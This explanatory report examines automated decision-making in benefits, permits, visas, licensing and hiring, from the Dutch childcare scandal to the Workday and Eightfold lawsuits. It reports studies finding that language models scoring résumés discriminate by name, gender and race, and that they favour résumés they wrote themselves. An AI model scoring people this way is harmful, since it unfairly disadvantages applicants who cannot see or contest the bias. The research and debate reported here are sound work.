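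For simpler mistakes, such as wrong arithmetic or a missing social security number, the IRS can correct the return and bill the taxpayer immediately, and the taxpayer has 60 days to object. US law requires a supervisor to approve most penalties in writing, but exempts those that a computer calculates automatically. The exemption makes sense for a fixed percentage charged on a late payment, because a supervisor would have nothing to judge. It makes less sense for a penalty that depends on whether someone was careless or dishonest, because a missed deadline or a data match can't establish that.

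### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority administered an allowance that helps working parents pay for childcare. Parents receive monthly instalments based on an estimate of their income and childcare hours, and the final amount is settled afterwards. A family can therefore spend the money on a nursery in good faith and later be told to repay it.

*In the Netherlands, a Discriminatory Algorithm has Impoverished Thousands of Families* by Eychenne describes an algorithm that, from 2013, gave each claimant a score between 0 and 1 for the supposed probability that the claim was wrong or fraudulent. Claims with high scores went to officials for checking. DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports Amnesty International's finding that one input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The model also adjusted itself over time, and Amnesty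 argues that this created a loop in which it kept marking non-Dutch applicants as risks more often than Dutch ones.

An official did review the high scores, but got no information about why a score was high, as Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) points out. The official had to work out what the flagged family might have done wrong. In 2014 the tax office asked Leigh-Anne Jansen and her husband to prove that they had spent the allowance on childcare. They sent the documents, but Jansen told Eychenne that the office kept asking for more without saying which documents it wanted. Then it stopped the allowance and demanded repayments of €7,000, €9,000 and €5,000 for earlier years.

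The recovery rules made such suspicions financially ruinous. For years the tax authority took an all-or-nothing view of the law. A parent who couldn't prove that she had paid her full share of the nursery's fees lost the whole year's allowance. If she had received €12,000 and couldn't account for €300, she had to repay the full €12,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. Parents whom the authority accused of intent or gross negligence usually couldn't get an affordable repayment plan.

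People disagree about how much the algorithm is to blame. Amnesty puts it at the centre, but the authority also went after parents in groups by investigating childminding agencies and stopping the allowance of the families who used them, which didn't require a risk score. The model influenced which families suffered, but the severity of the harm came largely from the all-or-nothing rule. If the authority had kept the biased model but reclaimed only the €300, the scandal would have been one of discrimination and harassment, and few families would have lost their homes. If it had kept the rule but picked families at random, it would still have ruined people, but without singling out foreigners.

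The Dutch tax office falsely accused 26,000 families of fraud between 2005 and 2019, according to IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid*. Many lost their homes or jobs. Some couples divorced, and child-protection services took some children away from their parents. The childcare benefit scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. The country's data protection authority later fined the tax office €2.75 million for its handling of claimants' dual nationality, which it called "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper", according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

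### Six years of redress

Compensation has taken far longer and cost far more than the government expected in 2020, when it thought there were several thousand victims. About 69,000 people applied, and officials recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims. Every recognised parent gets at least €30,000, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026), a February notice on the Dutch government's website. By then officials had finished the main assessment of every case, though about 7,400 parents had objected to the result. The average payment is just over €40,000, according to Rijksoverheid's March notice, *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026).

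That sum doesn't cover everyone's losses. By March about 19,000 parents had claimed for further damage, such as a lost house or job, and 3,300 had received money for it. About 9,000 were waiting for a commission that works out each person's actual loss. At its pace, the commission would have needed another 15 years to clear the queue, so the government asked the waiting parents to switch to one of two faster routes that pay standard amounts.

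Even those have been slow. IamExpat reports that about 80% of parents chose the route run by an independent foundation, which interviews each parent and takes around 180 days. The government's online route takes 45. The state secretary told the foundation to raise its output from 300 files a month to 675. If 80% of the 15,700 or so parents still waiting in March go through the foundation, the higher output would cut the time needed to clear their files from about three and a half years to a year and a half. More than 4,000 people were also waiting for help from their local council, and children and young people in Amsterdam waited 15 months on average.

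The government may then have compensated parents who were not victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which spoke to seven people closely involved and saw internal emails and memos. The government had recognised parents as victims if the tax authority stopped their allowance without first sending a letter that let them respond. Officials warned from the beginning that the authority's records showed it had sent many such letters. According to NRC's sources, senior officials and politicians blocked use of those records because they feared seeming to treat parents unfairly again. The government's auditors confirmed in 2026 that the records were accurate.

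20,000 wrongful grants at €30,000 each would have cost at least €600 million. Subtracting those grants from the 44,000 people who received compensation leaves 24,000, close to the 26,000 families that the tax office falsely accused, though the two counts may not cover the same people. The ministry didn't explicitly deny NRC's findings but replied that nobody can draw a well-founded conclusion without reassessing every file.

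The government had wronged people by presuming fraud, and it tried to correct this by presuming that claimants were honest. This was quick and humane, but officials again didn't judge each case on all the evidence. The commission did judge each case fully, and its queue was 15 years long. An organisation that keeps good records of why it refused each person can avoid some of this choice between speed and full assessment, because it can at least find the people it needs to pay.

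Lawyers still disagree about who counts as harmed. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the Dutch state liable to three children of an affected mother. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* reports that over eight benefit years the authority reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000, part of it rightly. It deducted the debts from her other benefits, so one disputed claim reduced the money she needed for rent and health insurance. A 2017 order on her wages left her €1,359 of her €3,718 gross monthly pay, and the authority didn't lift it until 2022. She eventually received €197,092, and her children received €22,000 between them under a fixed scheme.

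The judges held that the state should have considered the children's interests and could have foreseen what the mounting debts would do to the family. They called the case exceptional, so other children can't automatically rely on the ruling. Eight days later, three members of parliament asked the government about the ruling (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

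The scandal also left the Netherlands with less control over fraud. The benefits office stopped intensive checks in 2020 and restarted them in stages from 2025. Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Kabinet* (2026) reports that the government can't say how much money it loses to fraud and error. The design of the allowances also still creates debts. The office issued 576,000 large repayment demands in 2024, and at the start of 2025 about 177,000 households had owed money for more than 27 months. The government plans to abolish the childcare allowance and pay nurseries directly. That would do more for parents than a better risk model, because they would no longer receive money they might have to repay.

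### What a permit application goes through

A licensing office has to worry about people who never applied for anything. If it lets an unsafe house go up, the neighbours may suffer along with the owner. Suppose a couple want to rebuild a house that burned down. The planning office handles their application in three steps:

1. *Completeness.* Are the drawings, proof of ownership and fee all there?
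2. *Rules.* Is the house low enough, and far enough from the boundary?
3. *Discretion.* Where the rules leave room, should the office allow it? A neighbour may object to the shade, or the couple may ask for an exception because their plot is an awkward shape.

Software suits completeness checks and many rule checks because the answers are definite. It is poorly suited to discretionary decisions, because two officers who both know the rules can reasonably disagree, and someone has to give affected neighbours reasons. Some rule checks also require judgement. For example, checking whether a house is far enough from the boundary may mean deciding whether a covered porch is part of the house.

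The building-permit checker in Los Angeles covers only the first two steps. After the wildfires of January 2025, California's governor announced that the city and county would get eCheck, software from the Australian company Archistar that compares digital plans with local planning and building codes. Applicants can run it before they submit their plans, so they can correct problems first. Officials still review the application and issue the permit, so eCheck is decision support.

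Even so, the software can cause a refusal that nobody records. If it misreads a 1.5-metre gap as 1.2 metres, the couple may redraw a house that already complied, or give up on the extra bedroom. The office receives a plan that passes and never learns about the first one. To measure this, the office could keep the plans that failed and have an officer check a random sample. Plans that the software wrongly passes are easier to catch while officers still review every plan, provided that automation bias doesn't make them careless.

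### Canada's visa triage

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), has run the best-documented system that is allowed to make positive decisions but not negative ones. An officer assesses both a visitor's eligibility and their admissibility. Eligibility is whether the person meets the conditions of the visa, such as having enough money for the trip. Admissibility is whether there are security or criminal grounds for keeping them out.

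IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains how officers and an automated tool divide the work, using the example of the visitor record, a document that lets someone stay in Canada longer. The tool identifies routine applications, which an officer would very probably approve, and confirms that they are eligible. It sends the rest to an officer without refusing them or recommending refusal. An officer does the background checks for every applicant and makes the final decision. Some of the tool's rules come from officers and others from machine learning on the department's past files.

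The department extended the approach gradually:

- In 2018 it began to sort visitor visa applications from China and India and to confirm eligibility for some of them, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022).
- In January 2022 it extended sorting to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada, as IRCC (2022) announced.
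- In November 2025 it published an assessment of a similar tool for people in Canada who want to extend a study permit. The tool follows a decision tree, which is a series of branching yes-or-no tests, and can't refuse anyone.

Immigration News Canada, a site for immigrants, counts more than seven million applications assessed by automation since 2017. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, an official briefing note, says that none of the department's AI tools "can make or recommend refusals".

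This is a cleaner form of approve-only automation than Medicare's WISeR pilot, since nobody earns money from a refusal. But the phrase "final decision" overstates the human role in an approval. In routine cases the officer checks for security and criminal problems and may treat eligibility as settled, so the officer may not notice if the tool has wrongly cleared someone who can't support himself in Canada.

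Even if a tool is barred from refusing applications, its sorting can harm the people it doesn't clear. Suppose 700 of 1,000 applicants qualify, and the tool correctly clears 400 of them. The officers receive the other 600, of whom 300 qualify. The tool has refused nobody, but the share of qualified people among the officers' files has fallen from 70% to 50%. An officer used to refusing half her files may judge an unclear bank statement more harshly than if she had seen the full range of applicants. She can also infer that the tool didn't classify the applicant as routine, which is a mild form of advice.

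The learned rules could also preserve past unfairness, as insurers' models might. If officers used to refuse genuine students from one country too often, the tool will rarely classify similar applicants as routine, so they will wait longer and face more scrutiny. IRCC could test for this by mixing some applications the tool cleared into the officers' pile, unmarked, and comparing how officers treat similar applicants.

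Applicants can't run that test themselves. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that University of Toronto researchers compared the department's published assessment of the visa tool with thousands of posts on Canadian immigration forums. People who had been refused, delayed for a long time or asked for more documents often couldn't tell whether the automated sorting had affected them. Forum posts overrepresent unhappy applicants, so the study can't show how often sorting causes trouble. It does identify a cheap improvement, telling each applicant whether an officer or the tool assessed their eligibility.

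### Licences from AI agents in the Emirates

The UAE has the most ambitious plan for AI in licensing. In April 2026 its government announced that AI agents would run half of federal sectors, services and operations within two years. Khaleej Times' *Agentic AI to run 50% of UAE govt services* (2026) quotes consultants and software executives who expect agents to handle trade licences, visa renewals and building approvals in the background. Some of their companies sell the technology.

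The live services are narrower. The table shows those that WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), a report by the state news agency, described in October, alongside the national plan:

| Service | Status | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi's TAMM AutoGov | Live | Renews certain licences without the holder having to apply |
| Trade licence renewal in Ajman | Live, first renewal in July 2026 | Notifies the business, has it renew its lease if necessary, then renews the licence |
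| OneClick in Ajman's free zones | Launched in 2026 | Takes an investor from a business idea to a new licence in one conversation |
| Half of federal services run by agents | Plan, due by spring 2028 | Not yet specified for most licences |

Officials in Ajman described their first renewal as fully automated. But *Ajman uses agentic AI to renew trade licence in UAE government first* (The National, 2026) reports that the system also "requests approval" from departments, and neither article says whether a person or another program gives that approval. WAM reports that TAMM processes 95% of requests "using AI", which could mean that software decides them or only sorts them. All these figures come from the government, which hasn't published error rates.

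Renewals are a sensible place to start automating, because an official has already approved the business once and most of the facts haven't changed. But a restaurant that has blocked its fire exit since the last inspection looks the same in the records as one that hasn't, so an automatic system could renew a licence that should have lapsed. Automatic renewal is safe only if something else, such as a regular inspection, reveals the change and stops the renewal. The European Union accepts a similar risk in some service trades, where an application counts as approved if the authority doesn't answer in time.

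None of these live systems in Los Angeles, Canada and the Emirates is known to refuse a licence or permit by itself, whereas the American tax software automatically disallows a credit when nobody replies.

An agent may still stop someone without refusing them. Dubai's transport authority has developed a version of its virtual assistant that requires drivers to pay their fines before it renews their vehicle registration. A driver who thinks a fine is wrong can't complete the renewal there without paying it. He has no refusal to appeal, like a patient whose insurer sends back an incomplete request.

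## Ranking and interviewing job candidates

Job applicants who hear nothing back have no refusal to appeal either, and they can't tell whether a recruiter read the application.

Suppose Marta applies online to be a payroll clerk at a hotel group. She ran the payroll at a building firm for six years, then spent two years caring for her father. Her application takes this route:

1. Software *parses* her résumé, which means that it extracts employers, dates and skills and stores them in a database.
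2. She answers *knockout questions*, such as whether she may work in the country. A wrong answer ends the application.
3. A model *scores* how well she fits the job.
4. Software *ranks* the applicants by score, and a recruiter reads from the top.
5. A recruiter or an AI *interviews* her.
6. A hiring manager decides whether to make an *offer*.

A parsing error can get a qualified applicant rejected. If the software misreads a two-column résumé and attaches her dates to the wrong employer, it may record six years of payroll work as two, and a rule that requires three years' experience will reject her. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that Jill Hughes, one of the people suing the HR software company Workday, says she was wrongly told in some rejections that she didn't meet a minimum requirement. Nobody has established why, but an employer could look for such errors by searching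 for rejected applicants whose résumés contradict the stated reason.

A candidate's score depends on what the developers chose to predict. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) imagines an employer that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. Its model would mark down people who live far away and rely on bad public transport, even if they do better work. He also describes a 1980s case in which a British medical school sorted applications with a program based on its own past admissions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the school's selectors had. Newer tools often compare the wording of a résumé with that of the job advert instead. This relies less on past choices but favours applicants who describe their work in the employer's terms.

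Employers usually buy ranking and interviewing tools from a supplier. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes three that Workday sells. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and Fetch searches the employer's past applicants for people to suggest. Each customer chooses which to switch on. Past applicants whom Fetch doesn't suggest may not know there was a vacancy.

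### How many good applicants a ranking buries

Candidates ranked below the point where the recruiter stops reading are rejected, and that point depends on how busy the recruiter is. Marta could have the same score for two vacancies, but a recruiter could read her application carefully for the one that attracted 40 people and not read it at all for the one that attracted 400.

How much this matters depends on how closely the scores follow real ability. The recruiter from earlier received 400 applications and read the first 25. If scores and ability both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5, which would be very good for any method of choosing staff, about seven of the 25 best applicants would be among those she read. If she had picked 25 applications at random, she could have expected to find one or two of the best (25 × 25 ÷ 400 ≈ 1.6).

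The ranking is therefore about four times better than chance, but it still leaves around 18 of the 25 strongest applicants unread. The recruiter sees several good people on the first page, so she concludes that the tool works and has no reason to read the later pages.

### An AI interviewer in a call-centre recruiter

The best evidence on AI in hiring concerns interviews. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits staff for other firms, covering 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, reports that 67,056 of the applications were eligible and that the experiment's main results compare the 53,660 that the researchers randomly assigned to a human or an AI interviewer. The other eligible applicants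 could choose between the two.

The AI, a voice agent called Anna AI, told applicants at the start that it was not human. It followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and could ask its own follow-up questions. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test and decided whether to make an offer, and applicants knew this.

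Offers went to 9.73% of applicants assigned to the AI interviewer and 8.70% of those assigned to a human, an increase of 12%, or about 103 more offers per 10,000 applicants. The AI group was also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. Among people who had accepted an offer, the AI group was 6% more likely to do each. This suggests that recruiters had not merely become more lenient, since the extra hires should then have left sooner. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), the 2026 version of the paper, adds that workers hired from the AI group were no less productive.

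The transcripts suggest why. The AI was slightly more likely than human interviewers to cover the required topics and to open and close the conversation naturally (42% of interviews, against 39%), and its applicants gave more of the kinds of answer that usually led to an offer. Recruiters gave some of these applicants medium interview scores instead of low ones, but gave no more high scores. Recruiters had also conducted the human-led interviews themselves but only reviewed the AI-led ones, which may have affected their judgments, since an interviewer may remember an awkward silence that a reviewer would skim past.

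About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the voice agent had technical problems in 7% of cases. The gains already reflect these problems, since the main comparison includes everyone assigned to the AI. Recruiters took about twice as long to review AI-led interviews as human-led ones, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, so the tool may save employers less recruiter time than they hope.

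Applicants rated AI and human interviews about equally, though they found the AI less natural, and 78% of those given a choice picked the AI. Those who picked it had lower test scores on average. Reports of gender discrimination fell from 5.98% to 3.30% with AI interviews. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that about 60% of the firm's recruiters had expected AI-led interviews to be worse.

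Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the partner firm after the study ended, and Google Cloud helped to fund the work. The researchers registered their plan in advance and say that the firm had no part in the analysis. The bigger limitation is that applicants were judged against a standard, not against each other, so an extra offer to one person took nothing from another. When applicants compete for a single vacancy, better interviews could change who is hired without raising the number of hires. Jabarian thinks that voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured roles best.

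Because recruiters made every decision, the experiment supports letting AI collect information about applicants. It offers no evidence on letting AI turn them down.

### Testing résumé screeners for bias

Researchers usually test for bias with a method taken from older studies of human recruiters, sending out identical résumés under different names and comparing the responses. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that, among about 5,000 résumés sent to employers in Boston and Chicago, those with white-sounding names got about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. In a study published in 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Black-sounding names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, and a minority of the companies accounted for much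 of the gap.

Researchers can test hiring software for bias by changing the name on a résumé and comparing the scores. The best-known early result, now dated, comes from a 2024 study by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington. They tested three open embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can measure how closely a résumé matches a job description. The study used more than 500 résumés and more than 500 job descriptions across nine occupations. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of tests and female-associated names in 11.1%. These percentages show how often the models favoured a group, but not by how much.

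In a 2025 paper, Jiafu An and colleagues had five models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024 or earlier) score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than equally qualified men and gave Black men lower ones. The researchers estimate that if employers used a cut-off score for hiring, these differences would change a candidate's chances by about one to three percentage points. Kline and colleagues found a gap of roughly the same size among human recruiters, but they measured real phone calls rather than a simulated cut-off.

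Language models can also favour Black candidates over white ones and women over men. In 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Instructions not to discriminate worked in a simple set-up. The researchers then added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10%. Interview rates now differed by up to 12% despite the instructions, consistently in favour of Black candidates and women. Altering the models' internal processing reduced the gap to below 2.5%.

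A gap that favours Black applicants or women is still discrimination against other applicants. The result of a bias test also depended on details that an employer might regard as harmless. A vendor's clean result on a bare prompt is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave once a customer has added two paragraphs on company culture.

Swapping names also fails to detect bias based on other facts about a candidate. Marta's two-year gap in employment would count against her under any name, and such gaps are more common among people who have cared for relatives or been ill. To test for this bias, a researcher has to remove the gap and keep everything else the same.

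Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang found in 2025 that language models also tend to choose résumés they have written themselves over those written by people or by other models, even when the content is equally good. No discrimination law covers this bias. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. The disadvantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. Simple countermeasures that made it harder for the model to recognise its own writing cut the bias by more than half.

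Marta can't find out which model the hotel group uses, but the most popular chatbot would be a good guess. For now, the advantage goes to people who happen to use the right product. If everyone uses the most popular one, the advantage disappears and the résumés become harder to tell apart.

The newest models in these tests date from 2025, and vendors have since replaced most of them. An employer can't assume that a 2026 model has the same bias or none, or that a bias will keep the same direction after the next update.

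### Workday and the vendor as the employer's agent

US employers are liable for discrimination in hiring even if software they bought caused it. Applicants have found it harder to hold the vendor liable, which doesn't employ the people it ranks. In two California lawsuits, applicants are trying to do so in different ways.

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has disabilities, sued Workday in 2023. He says employers using its tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in several cases within hours. He argues that the tools have a *disparate impact*, meaning that they disadvantage a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

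Federal discrimination law covers employers, employment agencies and employers' agents. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin decided that Workday was not an employment agency but could be an agent. She reasoned that screening and rejecting applicants is traditionally an employer's job, and that Mobley had alleged that employers delegated it to Workday's software. A company that sells spreadsheets doesn't become an agent when a customer uses one to sort applicants. The judge was assuming that the allegations were true and has not yet decided whether Workday acted as an agent, although Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire* treats the ruling as settling the question.

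In May 2025 Lin let people who were 40 or over and had applied through Workday since September 2020 join the age claim, and more than 15,000 did. In June 2026 she let most of an expanded complaint go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she held that applicants, many of whom live and applied for jobs outside California, could rely on the state's law because Workday allegedly designs and operates its screening tools there. ITPro reports that she also kept a claim that the software filters people out through proxies such as gaps in their employment history. This claim is the closest to Marta's situation.

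In September the plaintiffs asked to represent much wider groups of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked the judge to break up the group of 15,000. If she does, its members could still sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

Workday denies that its tools make hiring decisions or consider protected traits, and says it tests them for bias. Its November filings, which Bot Mutiny summarises, make these arguments:

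- Recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine the question of agency job by job.
- For most of the 15,000, nothing shows that its AI scored them at all.
- The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data contain no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.
- Applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

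The first argument is strong because the same ranking can amount to an automated rejection at a company where recruiters read only the first page and to decision support at one where they read the whole list, so it is hard to give one answer for all customers. The plaintiffs' best reply is that the score is the same everywhere, and that a biased score harms people lower down the list wherever recruiters start at the top.

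The last argument is weaker than it seems. Most applications anywhere end in rejection or silence, so the kind of outcome can't distinguish a biased employer from a fair one. To test for bias, one would have to compare how often older and younger applicants got through at the 112 employers, relative to the other 500, and that is impossible without the applicants' ages. The second argument is hard for applicants to answer because the records that would show whether the software scored them belong to Workday and its customers.

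### Eightfold and the score as a consumer report

In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks applicants for companies such as Microsoft and PayPal. They allege that Eightfold gathered data on them from social media and other sources, scored each applicant from 0 to 5, and passed the results to employers, who often discarded low scorers before a person looked at their applications. They don't claim that anyone discriminated against them.

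Their claim rests on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which regulates companies that assemble information about people and sell it to lenders, landlords or employers in *consumer reports*. Employers already follow this law when they order a criminal background check. They tell the applicant, get written permission, and, before rejecting anyone because of the report, give them a copy and time to dispute it. Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late* points out that a background check affects the few people who have a job offer, while a match score affects everyone who applies and comes with no notice or copy. If the score is a consumer report, employers must already take the same steps for all those applicants.

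This could help an applicant like Marta more than a discrimination claim. She would have to prove only that nobody followed the procedure, not that the decision was biased, and a right to see her file would let her discover that it listed two years instead of six. The law also allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so one violation for each of a million applicants would total $100 million to $1 billion.

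Eightfold replies that it sells software for employers' internal use and is not a reporting agency. It says it doesn't compile dossiers from outside sources or sell reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). In *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*, Jacobs reports that a spokesman told Reuters the company doesn't scrape social media, and that Eightfold says its models draw on more than a billion professional profiles. Both statements can be true, because a company can train a model on a billion profiles and still judge Marta only by what she submitted. The plaintiffs' case is much stronger if Eightfold added outside information to her file.

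TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* argues that a company doesn't become a reporting agency because its customers store personal data in its software, and that legislators should settle the matter. That is persuasive about storage, but Eightfold also scores applicants, which a database doesn't do. In 2024 the US consumer finance regulator said such scores were likely to be consumer reports, but it withdrew that guidance under the Trump administration.

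The two cases compare as follows:

| | *Mobley v. Workday* | *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | The vendor is the employer's agent | The vendor's score is a consumer report |
| What applicants must show | The tools put a protected group at a disadvantage | The vendor supplied reports without following the procedure |
| Vendor's main answer | Employers make the decisions | It sells software, not reports |
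| Stage | Hearing on group claims on 9 March 2027 | In federal court; no ruling on the motion to dismiss by early October 2026 |

Neither court has found that a vendor broke the law. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) also describes two recent discrimination cases that employers won without the question of AI coming up.

### The rules employers must follow

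Since July 2023, employers in New York City may not use a tool that scores applicants and largely replaces or outweighs human judgement unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool beforehand. Penalties reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

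Few employers seem to comply. Researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. They couldn't tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because an employer can decide that its recruiters have enough discretion for the law not to apply to its tool, and nobody can check that from a website. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, criticised the city's enforcement. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at 32 companies where city officials had found one.

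The audit itself has a weakness. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, then divides it by the share for the highest-scoring group:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{share of the group above the median}}{\text{share of the top group above the median}}$$

US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' selection rates as a warning sign. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and the women's scores average a fifth of a standard deviation lower. About 108 men and 92 women score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. But a recruiter who reads only the top 25 will see about 15 men and 10 women, a ratio of 0.67. The published audit, which uses the median, would look acceptable even though the ratio among the candidates the recruiter sees is well below 0.8. New York City's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer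 that publishes a bad result may keep using the tool.

Other states make employers answer for outcomes instead of requiring an audit:

| Rule | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California civil rights regulations | In force since October 2025 | Apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring tools, require employers to keep the data for four years, and make bias testing relevant to a claim |
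| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | In force since January 2026 | Bars AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring or firing, or that uses postcodes as a stand-in for a protected group; employers must tell people that they use AI |
| Connecticut's SB 5 | In force since October 2026 | Stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims |
| California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act" | Passed by the legislature; awaiting the governor's signature in late September 2026 | Would ban firing or disciplining workers by AI alone and require a notice afterwards |

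An older Illinois law also requires employers to explain the technology and get consent before using AI to analyse a recorded video interview. Colorado's 2024 act, which would have covered tools that merely influence a hiring decision, never took effect. National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed a narrower replacement in May.

California's four-year record-keeping rule may prove the most useful, because the applicants in the Workday case lack the kind of records it covers. Illinois's ban is broader than New York's audit duty, but someone must first notice the discriminatory effect, which an applicant cannot do if she sees only her own rejection.

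California's bill on firing would protect people who already have a job, so it would not help Marta. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes a ban on relying on AI alone, so an employer could comply by having a manager sign off on each dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier version in 2025, and employers in the state should check the status of the current one. Such a ban would be easier to enforce than one protecting the 375 candidates ranked below page one, because workers who are fired know it and can usually name the date and the manager.

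### How the software compares with human recruiters

Employers can receive more applications than recruiters have time to read. The 70,884 applications in the interview experiment were for 48 job postings, or nearly 1,500 per posting. A recruiter who spent two minutes on each would need about 49 hours per posting before speaking to anyone. Software that screens every application may therefore find better candidates than a recruiter who carefully reads only the first 50, even if the software assesses each one less accurately.

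There is also reason to doubt that people judge candidates better. The name-swap studies show that recruiters discriminated long before they had AI. In a study published in 2018, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li looked at 15 companies that tested applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often overruled the test's recommendation hired workers who left sooner. An override may show that a manager is paying attention, but it may also let in the favouritism the test was meant to keep out.

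Critics have the better argument on error. As with a national triage tool, a flaw in screening software affects everyone it assesses. A model that marks down career gaps does so for all 1,500 applicants, and for applicants to other employers that use the same tool. Consistency helps only if the software's criteria are right. Applicants seem to recognise this risk, though their answers depend on the question. ITPro reports that two-thirds of Americans told the polling organisation Pew that they didn't want to apply for a job through AI, while most applicants in the interview experiment chose the AI interviewer when they knew a person would make the decision.

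A major problem for employers is that a screening model learns only from applicants who got through. If it never puts anyone with a two-year employment gap on the first page, it gets no data on how well such people do. Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman studied this problem using data from a large US company recruiting for professional jobs. They compared a conventional model, which picked the applicants most like earlier successes, with one that gave extra credit to applicants it had little data about. Both chose people who were more likely to be hired than those the company's own recruiters had picked for interview. But the conventional model selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters had, while the exploring model selected more. Both models learned from the same past applicants, so the difference came from what the designers built each one to select for.

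## Why errors cost more when the AI decides

The comparison between recruiters and screening software also applies to the other fields. If an AI makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces, fewer applicants, patients and taxpayers are harmed. Suppose a benefits office decides 100,000 cases a year, its staff get 8% of them wrong, and an AI would get 5% wrong. Using the AI would spare 3,000 people a year from a wrong decision, and anyone who opposes it owes those people a reason. Critics often don't give one, perhaps because the news covers an AI's mistakes but not a tired official's.

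The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that the AI's mistakes do no more harm than the official's. With these figures, the handover stops being worthwhile once the AI's errors are on average 1.6 times as harmful (8 ÷ 5). The other two are that the AI will decide the same cases as the staff did, and that nobody was already correcting its output. Critics have challenged all three, with mixed success.

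### Losing the reviewer

Many organisations start by letting the AI recommend while a person checks, and remove the person later. The cost of that later step depends on how good the checking was. Let $e$ be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, $c$ the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and $o$ the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils by changing them. Then

$$\text{final error} = e(1-c) + (1-e)\,o$$

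The first term counts the AI errors the reviewer misses, and the second counts the errors she adds. Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and the reviewer catches 40% of its errors. If she wrongly changes 1% of the correct outputs, 3.95% of the final decisions are wrong, which is better than the AI's 5% without her. If she wrongly changes 4%, 6.8% of the final decisions are wrong, and the office would make fewer errors without her.

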